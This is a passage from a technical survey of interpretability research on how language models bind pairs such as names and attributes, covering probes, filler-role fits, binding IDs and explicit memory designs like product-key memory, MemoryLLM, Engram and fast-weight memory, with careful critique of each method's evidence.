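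Some results suggest that the answer was in the model. Llama 4 Scout rarely produced the right word, but its top token was a blank space in 76% of texts. Vocabulary projection, which uses no trained encoder, found the answer in 77% of texts, so the model probably retrieved the answer but failed to output it. The GPT-2 results are less clear. The probe found the answer in 69% of texts, while the projection found it in only 30%. This gap could come from information the projection misses or from the encoder.

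Bronzini and colleagues ran two controls. The probe found the answer in 8% of texts when they shuffled the activations, and in 10% when they unbound concepts unrelated to the text. Neither control rules out that the probe memorised pairs, because shuffling also destroys the information that the text is about Mexico. In about 2% of cases, the probe returned a word linked to the key in a different domain, such as a country's language instead of its currency. The researchers treat this as a sign that the probe memorised associations, and acknowledge that they couldn't measure how well their precautions worked.

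A stronger test would hold back some pairs when training the encoder. Another would train it on false pairs, such as Mexico with the yen. If the encoder learned these just as well, a correct "peso" would be weak evidence that the model had retrieved the word. The encoder's training may also explain some of the probe's failures. For arithmetic analogies such as "80 is to 160 as 98 is to", the probe found nothing in about 90% of cases in the two models examined. The researchers suggest that this format is rare in the models' training data, but arithmetic also made up only 6% of the analogies, so the encoder may have had too few examples.

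A second experiment used questions about Wikipedia passages. The encoder learned to produce a bundle of the nouns, verbs and adjectives in a question, without binding them into pairs. Its output had a similarity of 0.53 to the target for Llama 3.1, compared with 0.24 for shuffled activations. On 10,000 questions, the concepts it found became 4.8% less similar to the question while Llama wrote its answer, and 8.0% less similar when the answer was wrong. The researchers suggest that the model sometimes loses track of the question, but the correlation between answer quality and the share of question-related concepts was only 0.2, and GPT-2's wrong answers showed no comparable difference. A bundle without binding can show which topics are present but not which of them belong together.

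The probe translates activations into symbols but not back, so the main experiments could not check whether changing a symbol changes the model's answer. In preliminary work, the researchers trained a two-way version and used it to switch the language of the model's output, with success rates from 20% to 96% depending on the languages. The approach therefore allows causal tests, but this one changed a general setting rather than a stored pair.

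### Fitting roles and fillers

An encoder with tens of millions of parameters can hide a lot of its own computation. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, fit a much more restricted formula, and in the opposite direction. They predict a model's activation *h* from the words in the text, using Smolensky's tensor products:

$$h\approx W\,\mathrm{vec}\Bigl(\sum_i f_i\,r_i^{\top}\Bigr)+b$$

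Here $f_i$ is the vector for a filler and $r_i$ is the vector for its role. The operation vec turns the table of numbers into one long vector, which the matrix *W* maps to the model's activation space. Training adjusts the filler and role vectors, *W* and the constant *b*, while the model stays fixed.

The researchers tested this on 29,645 sentences such as "the actor will see the chef", built from 77 occupations and five verbs. The subject, verb and object were the roles. For language models, they used the activation at the final full stop, after the model had read the whole sentence. They also tested embedding models, which turn a text into a single vector for search. The formula explained the following share of the variance on unseen sentences:

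| Type | Model | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding model | ModernBERT | 94% |
| Embedding model | EmbeddingGemma | 92% |
| Embedding model | Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 90% |
| Language model | GPT-OSS-20B | 74% |
| Language model | Qwen3-8B | 71% |
| Language model | OLMo-2-13B | 64% |

The fit is worse for language models, possibly because they aren't trained to summarise a sentence at its full stop. Even for the embedding models, a good fit doesn't establish that the model binds words to roles. There are 82 words and three roles, while the filler vectors have at least 128 entries and the role vectors have four, so the outer products of all the combinations can be linearly independent. The matrix *W* could then assign any vector to "actor as subject" and an unrelated one to "actor as object". On these sentences, the formula can therefore fit anything that a simple sum could fit with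 a separate vector for each word in each role.

In a further experiment, Zhang and McCoy separated the two explanations by leaving seven nouns out of the subject position during training and seven others out of the object position. If the representations were sums of unrelated vectors, the vector for "professor" as an object would not help predict the vector for "professor" as a subject. The formula still explained 95% of the variance in sentences with these new combinations, compared with 97% in other unseen sentences. The familiar words in each sentence help, but the small drop is good evidence that the same noun has related representations in both roles. The researchers report this test only for the embedding models and for small networks trained on number sequences, so we don't know whether language models would pass it.

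### Deriving probes and autoencoders

If activations do have this structure, several standard tools follow from it. A linear probe is a classifier that reads one property, such as the subject of a sentence, from an activation. To derive one, Zhang and McCoy first undo *W* approximately with a matrix $W^{+}$, which gives back the table of fillers and roles. They then multiply by a vector $u_j$ that has an inner product of 1 with role *j* and 0 with the other roles:

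$$\Bigl(\sum_i f_i\,r_i^{\top}\Bigr)u_j=f_j$$

This method recalled both capitals exactly from overlapping keys by replacing each key with a vector orthogonal to the others. Comparing the result with the list of fillers gives a score for each possible subject. Every step is linear, so together they form an ordinary probe that needs no training on labelled activations beyond the original fit.

In Qwen3-8B, the derived probe identified the subject with 99.7% accuracy and a trained probe with 99.9%. In ModernBERT, the derived probe reached 90% and the trained one 99%. The derived probes also tended to fail in the same places as the trained ones. In a small recurrent network trained to reverse number sequences, a trained probe identified the first number with only 59% accuracy and the derived one with 57%. Yet when the researchers replaced the network's real vector with the fitted one, its output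 stage still produced the right sequence in 99.96% of cases. A value can therefore be present even when a linear probe has difficulty reading it.

A sparse autoencoder can be derived in a similar way, by giving each combination of word and role its own latent. For "actor as subject", the latent measures how well the filler recovered from the subject role matches "actor". These autoencoders reconstructed 92–99% of the variance. This is higher than the formula's original fit for language models because an autoencoder starts from the activation and can adjust the strength of each latent, while the formula uses only the words. In ModernBERT, the derived latents separated sentences with and without their concept 99.8% of the time, compared with 73% for the latents of a standard TopK autoencoder, which was trained without labels.

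The derivations show that probes and autoencoders should work if activations have a filler-role structure. They don't show the reverse, since activations without that structure could support the same tools. Zhang and McCoy also tested the structure causally with prompts such as "the actor will see the student. the student will be seen by the", which a model should complete with "actor". Researchers normally change this answer to "linguist" by copying an activation from a second run in which the linguist is the subject. Zhang and McCoy instead calculated the change from the fitted vectors:

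$$W\,\mathrm{vec}\bigl((f_{\text{linguist}}-f_{\text{actor}})\,r_{\text{subject}}^{\top}\bigr)$$

The calculated changes had almost the same effects as copied activations across layers and token positions in three language models, with correlations above 0.999. The fitted difference evidently captures the part of the activation that matters for this answer, even though the formula leaves a quarter to a third of the variance unexplained.

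This approach makes pairings explicit and lets an investigator calculate how they interfere, but the investigator has to supply the structure. Zhang and McCoy chose sentences with three slots and specified in the formula which word filled each slot. Bronzini and colleagues likewise specified which words formed a pair, and their probe can't detect a concept that is missing from its codebook. Ordinary text has no fixed list of roles, so either method would need a way to find the roles and symbols before it could be used to discover pairs.

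### How models connect names and attributes within a text

A model that reads an ordinary text has to keep pairs apart without anyone specifying roles. Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, studied this with short texts that place Alice in the French capital and Bob in the Thai capital, naming only the countries, and then ask which city one of them lives in. They found that the model marks both members of a pair with a matching label, which they call a binding ID. The label is a vector added to the activation:

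$$\text{Alice}+b_E(1),\quad \text{France}+b_A(1),\qquad \text{Bob}+b_E(2),\quad \text{Thailand}+b_A(2)$$

The labels for names and countries are different vectors, but the model treats those with the same number as belonging together. To answer a question about Alice, it looks for the country whose label matches hers. This differs from binding by multiplication because no vector represents the pair. A transformer can bind by addition because each token has its own residual stream. If the model had to add everything into one vector, the total would be the same however we assigned the labels.

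Feng and Steinhardt estimated the difference between the two labels by averaging over 500 texts, then used it to swap the labels of the two countries in LLaMA 30B. Accuracy on the original pairs fell from over 99% to at most 3%, because the model now placed Alice in Bangkok and Bob in Paris. Swapping the labels of the names had the same effect, and swapping both restored accuracy to at least 97%. Random vectors of the same length had almost no effect.

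The labels are not specific to names and countries. When the researchers replaced the labels in three-pair texts with labels from texts about coloured shapes, accuracy was 71%, compared with 88% for the original task's own labels and 33% by chance. Labels from a task with longer attributes gave only 47%. Binding IDs are common but not universal. In one question-answering task, the model instead used a mechanism the researchers call direct binding.

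The labels also carry information about order. *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models* (2024) found a set of directions that encode whether an item came first, second or later in the text. Changing the activation along these directions changes which attribute the model assigns to an entity. This is compatible with Feng and Steinhardt's finding that moving the activations of two names past each other has almost no effect, because a label can record that Alice was mentioned first even if her activation later appears in a different place.

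Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, showed that order is not enough in longer lists. They tested nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, using texts like "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, Tim loves tea. What does Tim love?" They then took the last token's activation from a second text, in which Ann comes second and loves pie and the question is about her, and inserted it into the first. The model's new answer shows what information the activation carried:

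- "Jam" means that it carried the position, because Joe and jam are the second pair in the first text.
- "Ale" means that it carried the name Ann, whose partner in the first text is ale.
- "Pie" means that it pointed directly to the answer from the second text.

With 20 groups of items, position alone determined the answer near the beginning and end of the list, but in the middle it explained only about 20% of answers. Many of the other answers came from neighbouring groups. Feng and Steinhardt found that the model confuses labels whose vectors are close together. This would produce such errors if neighbouring positions have similar labels, and the errors would then be another form of crosstalk, between labels instead of stored pairs.

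Models make up for the vague position signal with the other two kinds of information. Which one they use depends partly on word order, because a model can't attend to later words. In "Tim loves tea", "tea" comes after "Tim", so the activation for "Tim" can't contain his drink. To answer "Who loves tea?", the model therefore needs a pointer to "Tim". To check that this was a pointer and not the answer itself, the researchers inserted an activation pointing to a word that was absent from the first text. The model did not produce that word, but it did when they inserted an activation from one layer later, after retrieval.

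Gur-Arieh and colleagues combined the three signals into a formula for the score of group *i*:

$$Y_i=w_{\text{pos}}\,\mathcal N(i\mid i_P,\sigma^2)+w_{\text{lex}}\,[i=i_L]+w_{\text{ref}}\,[i=i_R]$$

Position contributes a bell curve centered on group $i_P$, and the curve is wider in the middle of the list. The name adds only to the score of group $i_L$, and the pointer adds only to the score of group $i_R$. The formula's predictions for Gemma 2 2B had a similarity of 0.95 to the model's probabilities, on a scale from 0 to 1. A version that used only an exact position scored 0.44, slightly worse than assigning every group the same probability. When the researchers added 10,000 tokens of filler text, the position signal almost disappeared for the first half of the list, except for the first group.

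### Pairs in the text and pairs in the weights

These experiments recover pairs that the text has just supplied. The weights contain the procedure for labelling and matching items, but not the fact that Alice lives in France. Reading such pairs can show what a model is tracking, and the label swaps pass a causal check. However, these methods don't list any facts the model learned in training.

A bundle with 4,096 entries can hold about 100 pairs before retrieval becomes unreliable, whereas a square matrix of the same width could hold roughly 170,000 random pairs as a plain sum of outer products. Such a matrix has the form of Smolensky's tensor products, but in a language model it lacks the codebook that a vector-symbolic system has from the start.

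The analogy test comes closer to testing what the weights store, because "peso" is not in the text. If the model retrieved the word from its weights, then unbinding with Mexico queries the model's stored content. Before relying on such queries, an investigator would have to rule out that "peso" came from the encoder's own associations.

Feng and Steinhardt's capital-city experiment involves both kinds of pair. To place Bob in Bangkok, the model must link Bob to Thailand, which it learns from the text, and Thailand to Bangkok, which it learned in training. When the researchers swapped the countries' labels, the model placed Alice in Bangkok. The swap changed Alice's country, but the stored link between Thailand and Bangkok still worked.

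## Can a model be built with a memory that can be inspected?

Ordinary training leaves a model's keys and values unlabelled, so an inspector must work out a codebook afterwards. A designer can instead give the model a memory whose addresses have known meanings from the start. Layers built from a complete list of facts have such a memory on a small scale, as does the story-writing model with eight active neurons per layer. Several designs from 2026 apply the idea to general language models.

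*Memory for Large Language Models* (Zhoubian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls a memory explicit if it has its own interface for storing or retrieving information. It also distinguishes memories that stay fixed after training from those the model updates as it reads. Someone inspecting the model can examine a fixed memory once, but the contents of an updated memory depend on what the model has read so far.

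### Finding a slot with two small searches

The simplest explicit memory is a table of slots, each with a key and a value. The model compares a query with every key, picks the few slots that match best, and returns a weighted sum of their values. Comparing the query with every key becomes too slow when the table has millions of slots.

Product-key memory, which Lample and colleagues introduced in 2019, avoids this by assembling each key from two halves. The model splits its query into $q_1$ and $q_2$ and keeps two lists of √*N* half-keys, $a_i$ and $b_j$. Every combination of two half-keys is the address of one slot, with the score

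$$s_{ij}=q_1\cdot a_i+q_2\cdot b_j$$

The model finds the best *k* slots by taking the best *k* half-keys from each list and comparing only their *k*² combinations. Suppose a table has nine slots, the half-keys in the first list score 5, 4 and 1, and those in the second score 3, 1 and 0. To find the best two slots, the model keeps 5 and 4 from the first list and 3 and 1 from the second. Adding each pair gives 8, 6, 7 and 5, so the model reads the slots that scored 8 and 7.

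This shortcut always finds the best *k* slots. If a half-key is outside the best *k* in its list, any slot that uses it scores lower than the *k* slots that pair the better half-keys with the same other half. A table with a million slots therefore needs only about 2,000 comparisons, plus the *k*² sums.

The slot numbers show exactly which values the model has read, but not what each slot responds to. Training sets the half-keys and the values, so an inspector still has to work this out from texts, as with a neuron. The output also blends the values from several slots. In the comparison models in *Fast-weight Product Key Memory* (Zhao and Jones, 2026), an ordinary product-key layer read 128 slots for each token.

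### A table with an entry for every token

MemoryLLM, which Jaiswal and colleagues developed at Apple, uses the vocabulary as its list of addresses. Every feed-forward layer reads the token's original embedding $x_0$ instead of the residual stream, while attention works as usual:

$$x_{\ell+1}=x_\ell+\mathrm{Attn}_\ell(x_\ell)+\mathrm{FF}_\ell(x_0)$$

The vocabulary has 128,256 tokens, so each feed-forward layer has only 128,256 possible outputs. After training, we can compute them all and replace the layer with a table. For the largest model, with 24 layers and 2,048 entries in the residual stream, the tables hold 6.3 billion numbers and take up 12.6 GB. That is about eight times as many numbers as the 0.8 billion weights they replace. Rounding the numbers to 4 bits reduces the tables to 3.15 GB and hardly affects the model's predictions.

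The list of addresses covers every input the feed-forward layers can receive, so an inspector can look up what each layer adds for "France". One could also change the entry for "France" without changing any other, but this would affect every sentence containing the word, not just questions about the capital.

Editing the underlying neurons would be less precise, because changing one neuron would alter many entries. Jaiswal and colleagues grouped tokens by how strongly each neuron contributed to their outputs and found clusters of punctuation marks, personal names and places, so similar tokens rely on similar neurons. The researchers suggest using these clusters to edit knowledge or suppress toxic text.

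The drawback of a complete list is that the feed-forward layers can't respond to combinations of tokens. The entry for "Jordan" is the same whether the previous word is "Michael" or "River". If a fact depends on the full name, attention has to combine the parts, and the tables don't show how.

This restriction also makes the model less accurate for its size. The results after training on 50 billion tokens were as follows, where lower perplexity is better and the active parameters exclude the tables:

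| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Perplexity on web text | Perplexity on Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 265M | 265M | 23.2 | 32.2 |
| MemoryLLM | 737M | 245M | 22.1 | 30.0 |
| MemoryLLM | 1,208M | 402M | 20.9 | 27.3 |
| Ordinary | 737M | 737M | 19.7 | 25.5 |

Even the MemoryLLM with 1.2 billion parameters predicted text worse than an ordinary model with 737 million. It compares well only if its tables are not counted toward its size, which is reasonable when they are kept in cheap storage outside the graphics processor. With tables, the largest model took 14.4 milliseconds per token, compared with 21.5 for an ordinary model of the same total size. A compromise called Flex-MemoryLLM lets up to three-eighths of the feed-forward parameters take the residual stream as input, as they would in an ordinary model. This version performed nearly as well as the ordinary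 model, but a table cannot replace those parameters because their output depends on context.

Jaiswal and colleagues also tested what the tables contribute by halving the feed-forward outputs of the largest model. Accuracy fell by 70% on LAMBADA, where the model must predict the last word of a passage, and by 39% on a set of easy science questions, but by 1–11% on four tasks they class as reasoning. They conclude that the tables matter more for recall than for reasoning. Two of the tasks make this contrast less clear. On Winogrande, a reasoning task with two choices per question, the intact model scored 52%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, so its accuracy had little room to fall. LAMBADA isn't a pure test of stored facts, because the answers depend heavily on the passage itself.

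### A table of short phrases

Many names span several tokens, so a table of phrases could hold associations that a table of single tokens cannot. Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2026) at Peking University and the AI company DeepSeek built such a table, called Engram, in *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*. At each position, the model looks up two phrases, one made of the last two tokens and one made of the last three. It first merges variants of a token, such as those with and without a capital letter, which shrinks the vocabulary by 23%.

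The remaining tokens, about 100,000 of them, can form 10 billion pairs and a million billion triples, too many for each to have its own row. Engram therefore uses hashing, a fixed calculation that turns each phrase into a row number. Different phrases can get the same row number, so the model uses eight hash functions for pairs and eight for triples, each with its own table. It then joins the rows it finds into one vector *e*. Two phrases may share some of these rows but are unlikely to share all of them.

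The vector is the same wherever the phrase occurs, so the model has to decide whether it suits the context. It derives a key $k=W_Ke$ and a value $v=W_Ve$, compares the key with the residual stream *h*, and adds

$$\sigma\!\left(\frac{h\cdot k}{\sqrt d}\right)v$$

after rescaling *h* and *k*. The function σ turns the match into a number between 0 and 1, called the gate, which can suppress a phrase that doesn't fit or a vector distorted by shared rows. A short filter then mixes in the results from nearby positions.

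An inspector can calculate which rows any phrase uses. Finding the phrases that use a given row is harder, but the inspector could hash all the phrases in a large body of text and list those that map to that row. Changing the row would alter part of the vector for every phrase on the list. This is another case of superposition in weights, but the overlaps are known beforehand.

Cheng and colleagues compared a model containing Engram with a mixture-of-experts model, in which each token uses only a few of many small feed-forward networks, or experts. Both models had 26.7 billion parameters, used 3.8 billion of them per token, and were trained on 262 billion tokens. To make room for 5.7 billion parameters of memory in the Engram model, the researchers cut the selectable experts per layer from 72 to 55. The Engram model scored 60.4 on the MMLU knowledge test, compared with 57.4 for the other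 model, and 55.9 on a set of hard reasoning tasks, compared with 50.9. Its lead was smaller on two tests of factual recall, with 50.7 compared with 48.8 on TriviaQA and 19.4 compared with 19.2 on PopQA.

In this case, the explicit memory made the model more accurate without adding parameters. Smaller models did best when 20–25% of the parameters that are inactive on a given token were moved from experts to memory. Moving much more made predictions worse, because the table can't replace computation that depends on context. Lookup also adds little delay, because the row numbers depend only on the text and a computer can fetch the rows in advance. Keeping a 100-billion-parameter table in ordinary memory slowed an 8-billion-parameter model by only 2.8%.

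The gains in reasoning may arise because the table saves the early layers some of the work of assembling names. Ghandeharioun and colleagues showed in 2024 how a model gradually assembles "Diana, Princess of Wales". At the last token, its early layers represent the country, then a royal title, and Diana herself is first represented in layer 6. Cheng and colleagues found that with Engram, predictions based on intermediate layers approached the model's final prediction at an earlier layer than in the comparison model. Engram's representations of names in layer 5 were most similar to those in about layer 12 of the comparison model.

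The gates provide similar evidence. In the printed examples, they open at the end of "Alexander the Great", "the Milky Way" and "By the way". However, the model computes eight gates for each token, not all of them are interpretable, and the researchers displayed those that best matched such phrases.

### What a readable address leaves hidden

In both designs, a person can read the address but not what is stored there. The entry for "France" in MemoryLLM is 2,048 numbers per layer. To find out whether it contains Paris, we would need the same tools we use on an ordinary neuron's output vector, such as projection onto the vocabulary or a learned dictionary. The advantage is that we know which token each vector belongs to and have a complete list of the vectors.

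The entry may also just help the model recognise a name, while the facts are stored elsewhere. Cheng and colleagues switched off Engram's output in a trained model and found that it kept 81–93% of its performance on reading comprehension but only 29–44% on factual knowledge. They take this to mean that Engram's table is the model's main store of facts.

Another possible explanation is that early layers rely on the table to identify "Alexander the Great", and without it later layers may fail to retrieve facts that they store themselves. The comparison model also did nearly as well on TriviaQA with no table, so experts can hold most of the facts tested. As the researchers acknowledge, switching off a component that the model has always had also gives later layers inputs they never received in training. To separate these explanations, one could replace the rows for one name with those for another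 and check which facts change with them. In any case, any answers the model still gives without the table must come from the rest of the network, so reading every row would not reveal them.

### A memory written while the model reads

A memory can also get readable labels from a record of what the model wrote into it. Zhao and Jones, at the company Sakana AI, turned product-key memory into a store that changes as the model reads a text. Each memory has 262,144 slots, and each token reads eight of them. If the slots have values $V_i$ and weights $s_i$, the memory returns $\hat v=\sum_i s_iV_i$. The model then compares this with a target *v*, derived from the next token, and corrects the slots it has read:

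$$V_i\leftarrow V_i+g\,s_i\,(v-\hat v)$$

The gate *g*, between 0 and 1, reflects how much the model relies on the memory at that token. When several tokens in the same stretch of text read a slot, the model averages their corrections. A second rule adjusts the keys so that the model doesn't use the same few slots for everything.

In their main case study, Zhao and Jones hid five sentences of the form "ID-8320 is 964876" in a text of about 4,000 tokens and asked the model for one of the numbers. The model had two of these memories and read the text four times. For each digit of the model's answer, the researchers listed the 16 slots it used, along with the token last written to each slot and the words around that token.

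Most of the slots contained the right digit from the right sentence, but many were wrong. For the first digit, 9, 7 of the 16 slots were correct. Two pointed to a different number in the same text, and others to unrelated words such as "bottle" and "member". For the second digit, 13 were correct. Some wrong slots contained ID numbers that weren't among the five in the text, apparently left over from earlier tests. The model still produced all six digits because the correct slots outweighed the others.

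This is a rare case in which a person can trace a retrieved value to the words that produced it. But the label records only the latest write to a slot, whose vector can also contain older content. Under the correction formula, when a token reads eight slots with equal weights and the gate is fully open, one update moves the retrieved value only an eighth of the way to its target, and the rest of each slot's vector remains from before.

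Partial correction is probably also one reason rereading helps. In models without full attention, accuracy on this type of test often rose from below 10% after one reading to over 50% after two, and more readings raised it above 70%. The models could also do this with texts of 128,000 tokens, although they had trained on sequences of 4,000.

Adding three of these memories increased a small model from 112 million parameters to 519 million, with only 116 million active per token. Training ran at about a third of the original speed, which Zhao and Jones attribute to software that isn't yet optimised for such updates. In models with full attention, the memory's gates also stayed near zero, so the memory was barely used. An inspectable memory is of little use if the model can get the same information from a part that is harder to inspect. To get the models to use the memory, Zhao and Jones had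 to restrict attention to the last 512 tokens for most of the training.

### Do similar keys make written memories fail?

In *Attention Is Not Retention*, Zahn, Beton and Chana (2026) argue that memories of this general type can't be reliable. Recall without crosstalk requires orthogonal keys, but language models place similar sentences close together. They call this conflict the orthogonality constraint and conclude that facts learned during use need discrete addresses, as in a database. They don't apply the argument to facts a model learns slowly in training.

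Their main experiment used Kohonen's sum of outer products, with 384-entry vectors from a small text-embedding model as keys and values. Each fact took the form of a question about an attribute of an entity, and the keys had an average cosine similarity of about 0.7. The matrix recalled 40% of the facts when it stored 5, 20% when it stored 10, 5% when it stored 20 and 1.3% when it stored 75. The formula for random keys gives a plain sum of this size a capacity of about 2,400 pairs, so a lack of capacity can't explain the low recall.

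But key overlap alone can't explain it either. Suppose any two keys have the same inner product ρ. The matrix then returns

$$Wk_j=(1-\rho)\,v_j+\rho\sum_i v_i$$

The second term is the same for every query. If the values are orthogonal, the right one scores 1 and all others score ρ, so retrieval succeeds however many facts we store. Retrieval fails when the values also overlap, because the value most similar to all the others gains most from the shared term and can score highest for every query. The results fit this explanation, as each percentage corresponds to only one or two correct answers. The matrix's entries also shrank by 1% with every new fact, so by the 75th, the first fact had less than half the weight of the last.

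A shared term is easy to remove by subtracting the average key from every key. The remaining overlap between any two keys is then only −1/(*N* − 1) of their squared length, or about −0.01 for 75 facts. Real overlaps vary more, but methods such as ROME's covariance correction handle that case. Whenever the keys are linearly independent, as 75 keys with 384 entries normally are, some matrix recalls every value exactly. Zahn and colleagues did not try corrected keys or the error-correcting updates that the fast-weight memory uses. They acknowledge that their matrix is a simplified stand-in and that a system that separates similar keys could be an exception.

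Zahn and colleagues' test with wine measurements shows a limit of this correction. Sentences about the same property, such as "The pH of wine_00001 is 3.210", had a similarity of 0.96. Subtracting the average from such keys leaves vectors only a fifth as long, so a small change in the wording of a question could point to the wrong wine. They also stored the facts separately and searched for the closest embedding, which avoids superposition. With 10,000 facts, this search found the right one only 28% of the time, so much of the difficulty comes from the embeddings rather than from storing facts together.

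Another comparison used a modern Hopfield network, which works like attention. It recalled 97% of 100 Wikipedia facts but almost none of 5,000. This network stores every fact separately and weights each by $e^{\beta c}$, where *c* is the fact's similarity to the query, so the result depends on β. At the highest value tested, β = 8, a perfect match would receive less than 8% of the total weight among 16,309 facts with an average similarity of 0.1. With a much larger β, the network would behave more like a search for the closest match, which found the right fact 45.7% of the time.

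Zahn and colleagues instead propose storing each fact as a record, such as France, capital, Paris, at an address calculated from the first two items. Anyone can query, list and change these records, and retrieval is always correct for an exact address. But for questions in ordinary language, the system has to find the address by the same search that succeeded 45.7% of the time. The search succeeded 4.1% of the time when they stored the original sentences instead of records. The records also sit outside the model, so they don't show what its weights contain.

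The fast-weight memory is a better test of whether similar keys rule out shared storage. Its five hidden sentences differed only in their numbers, yet the model could retrieve the right one after rereading. Confusion between them affected some of the slots rather than the whole answer.

Its contents did not last. Zhao and Jones had the model read 4 million tokens from each of six fields in turn, including law, medicine and mathematics. Its predictions improved for each field as it read, but reading later fields often erased the gains. Each slot received an average of about 120 corrections per field. With so many tokens for each slot, even perfectly distinct keys would have had to share space.
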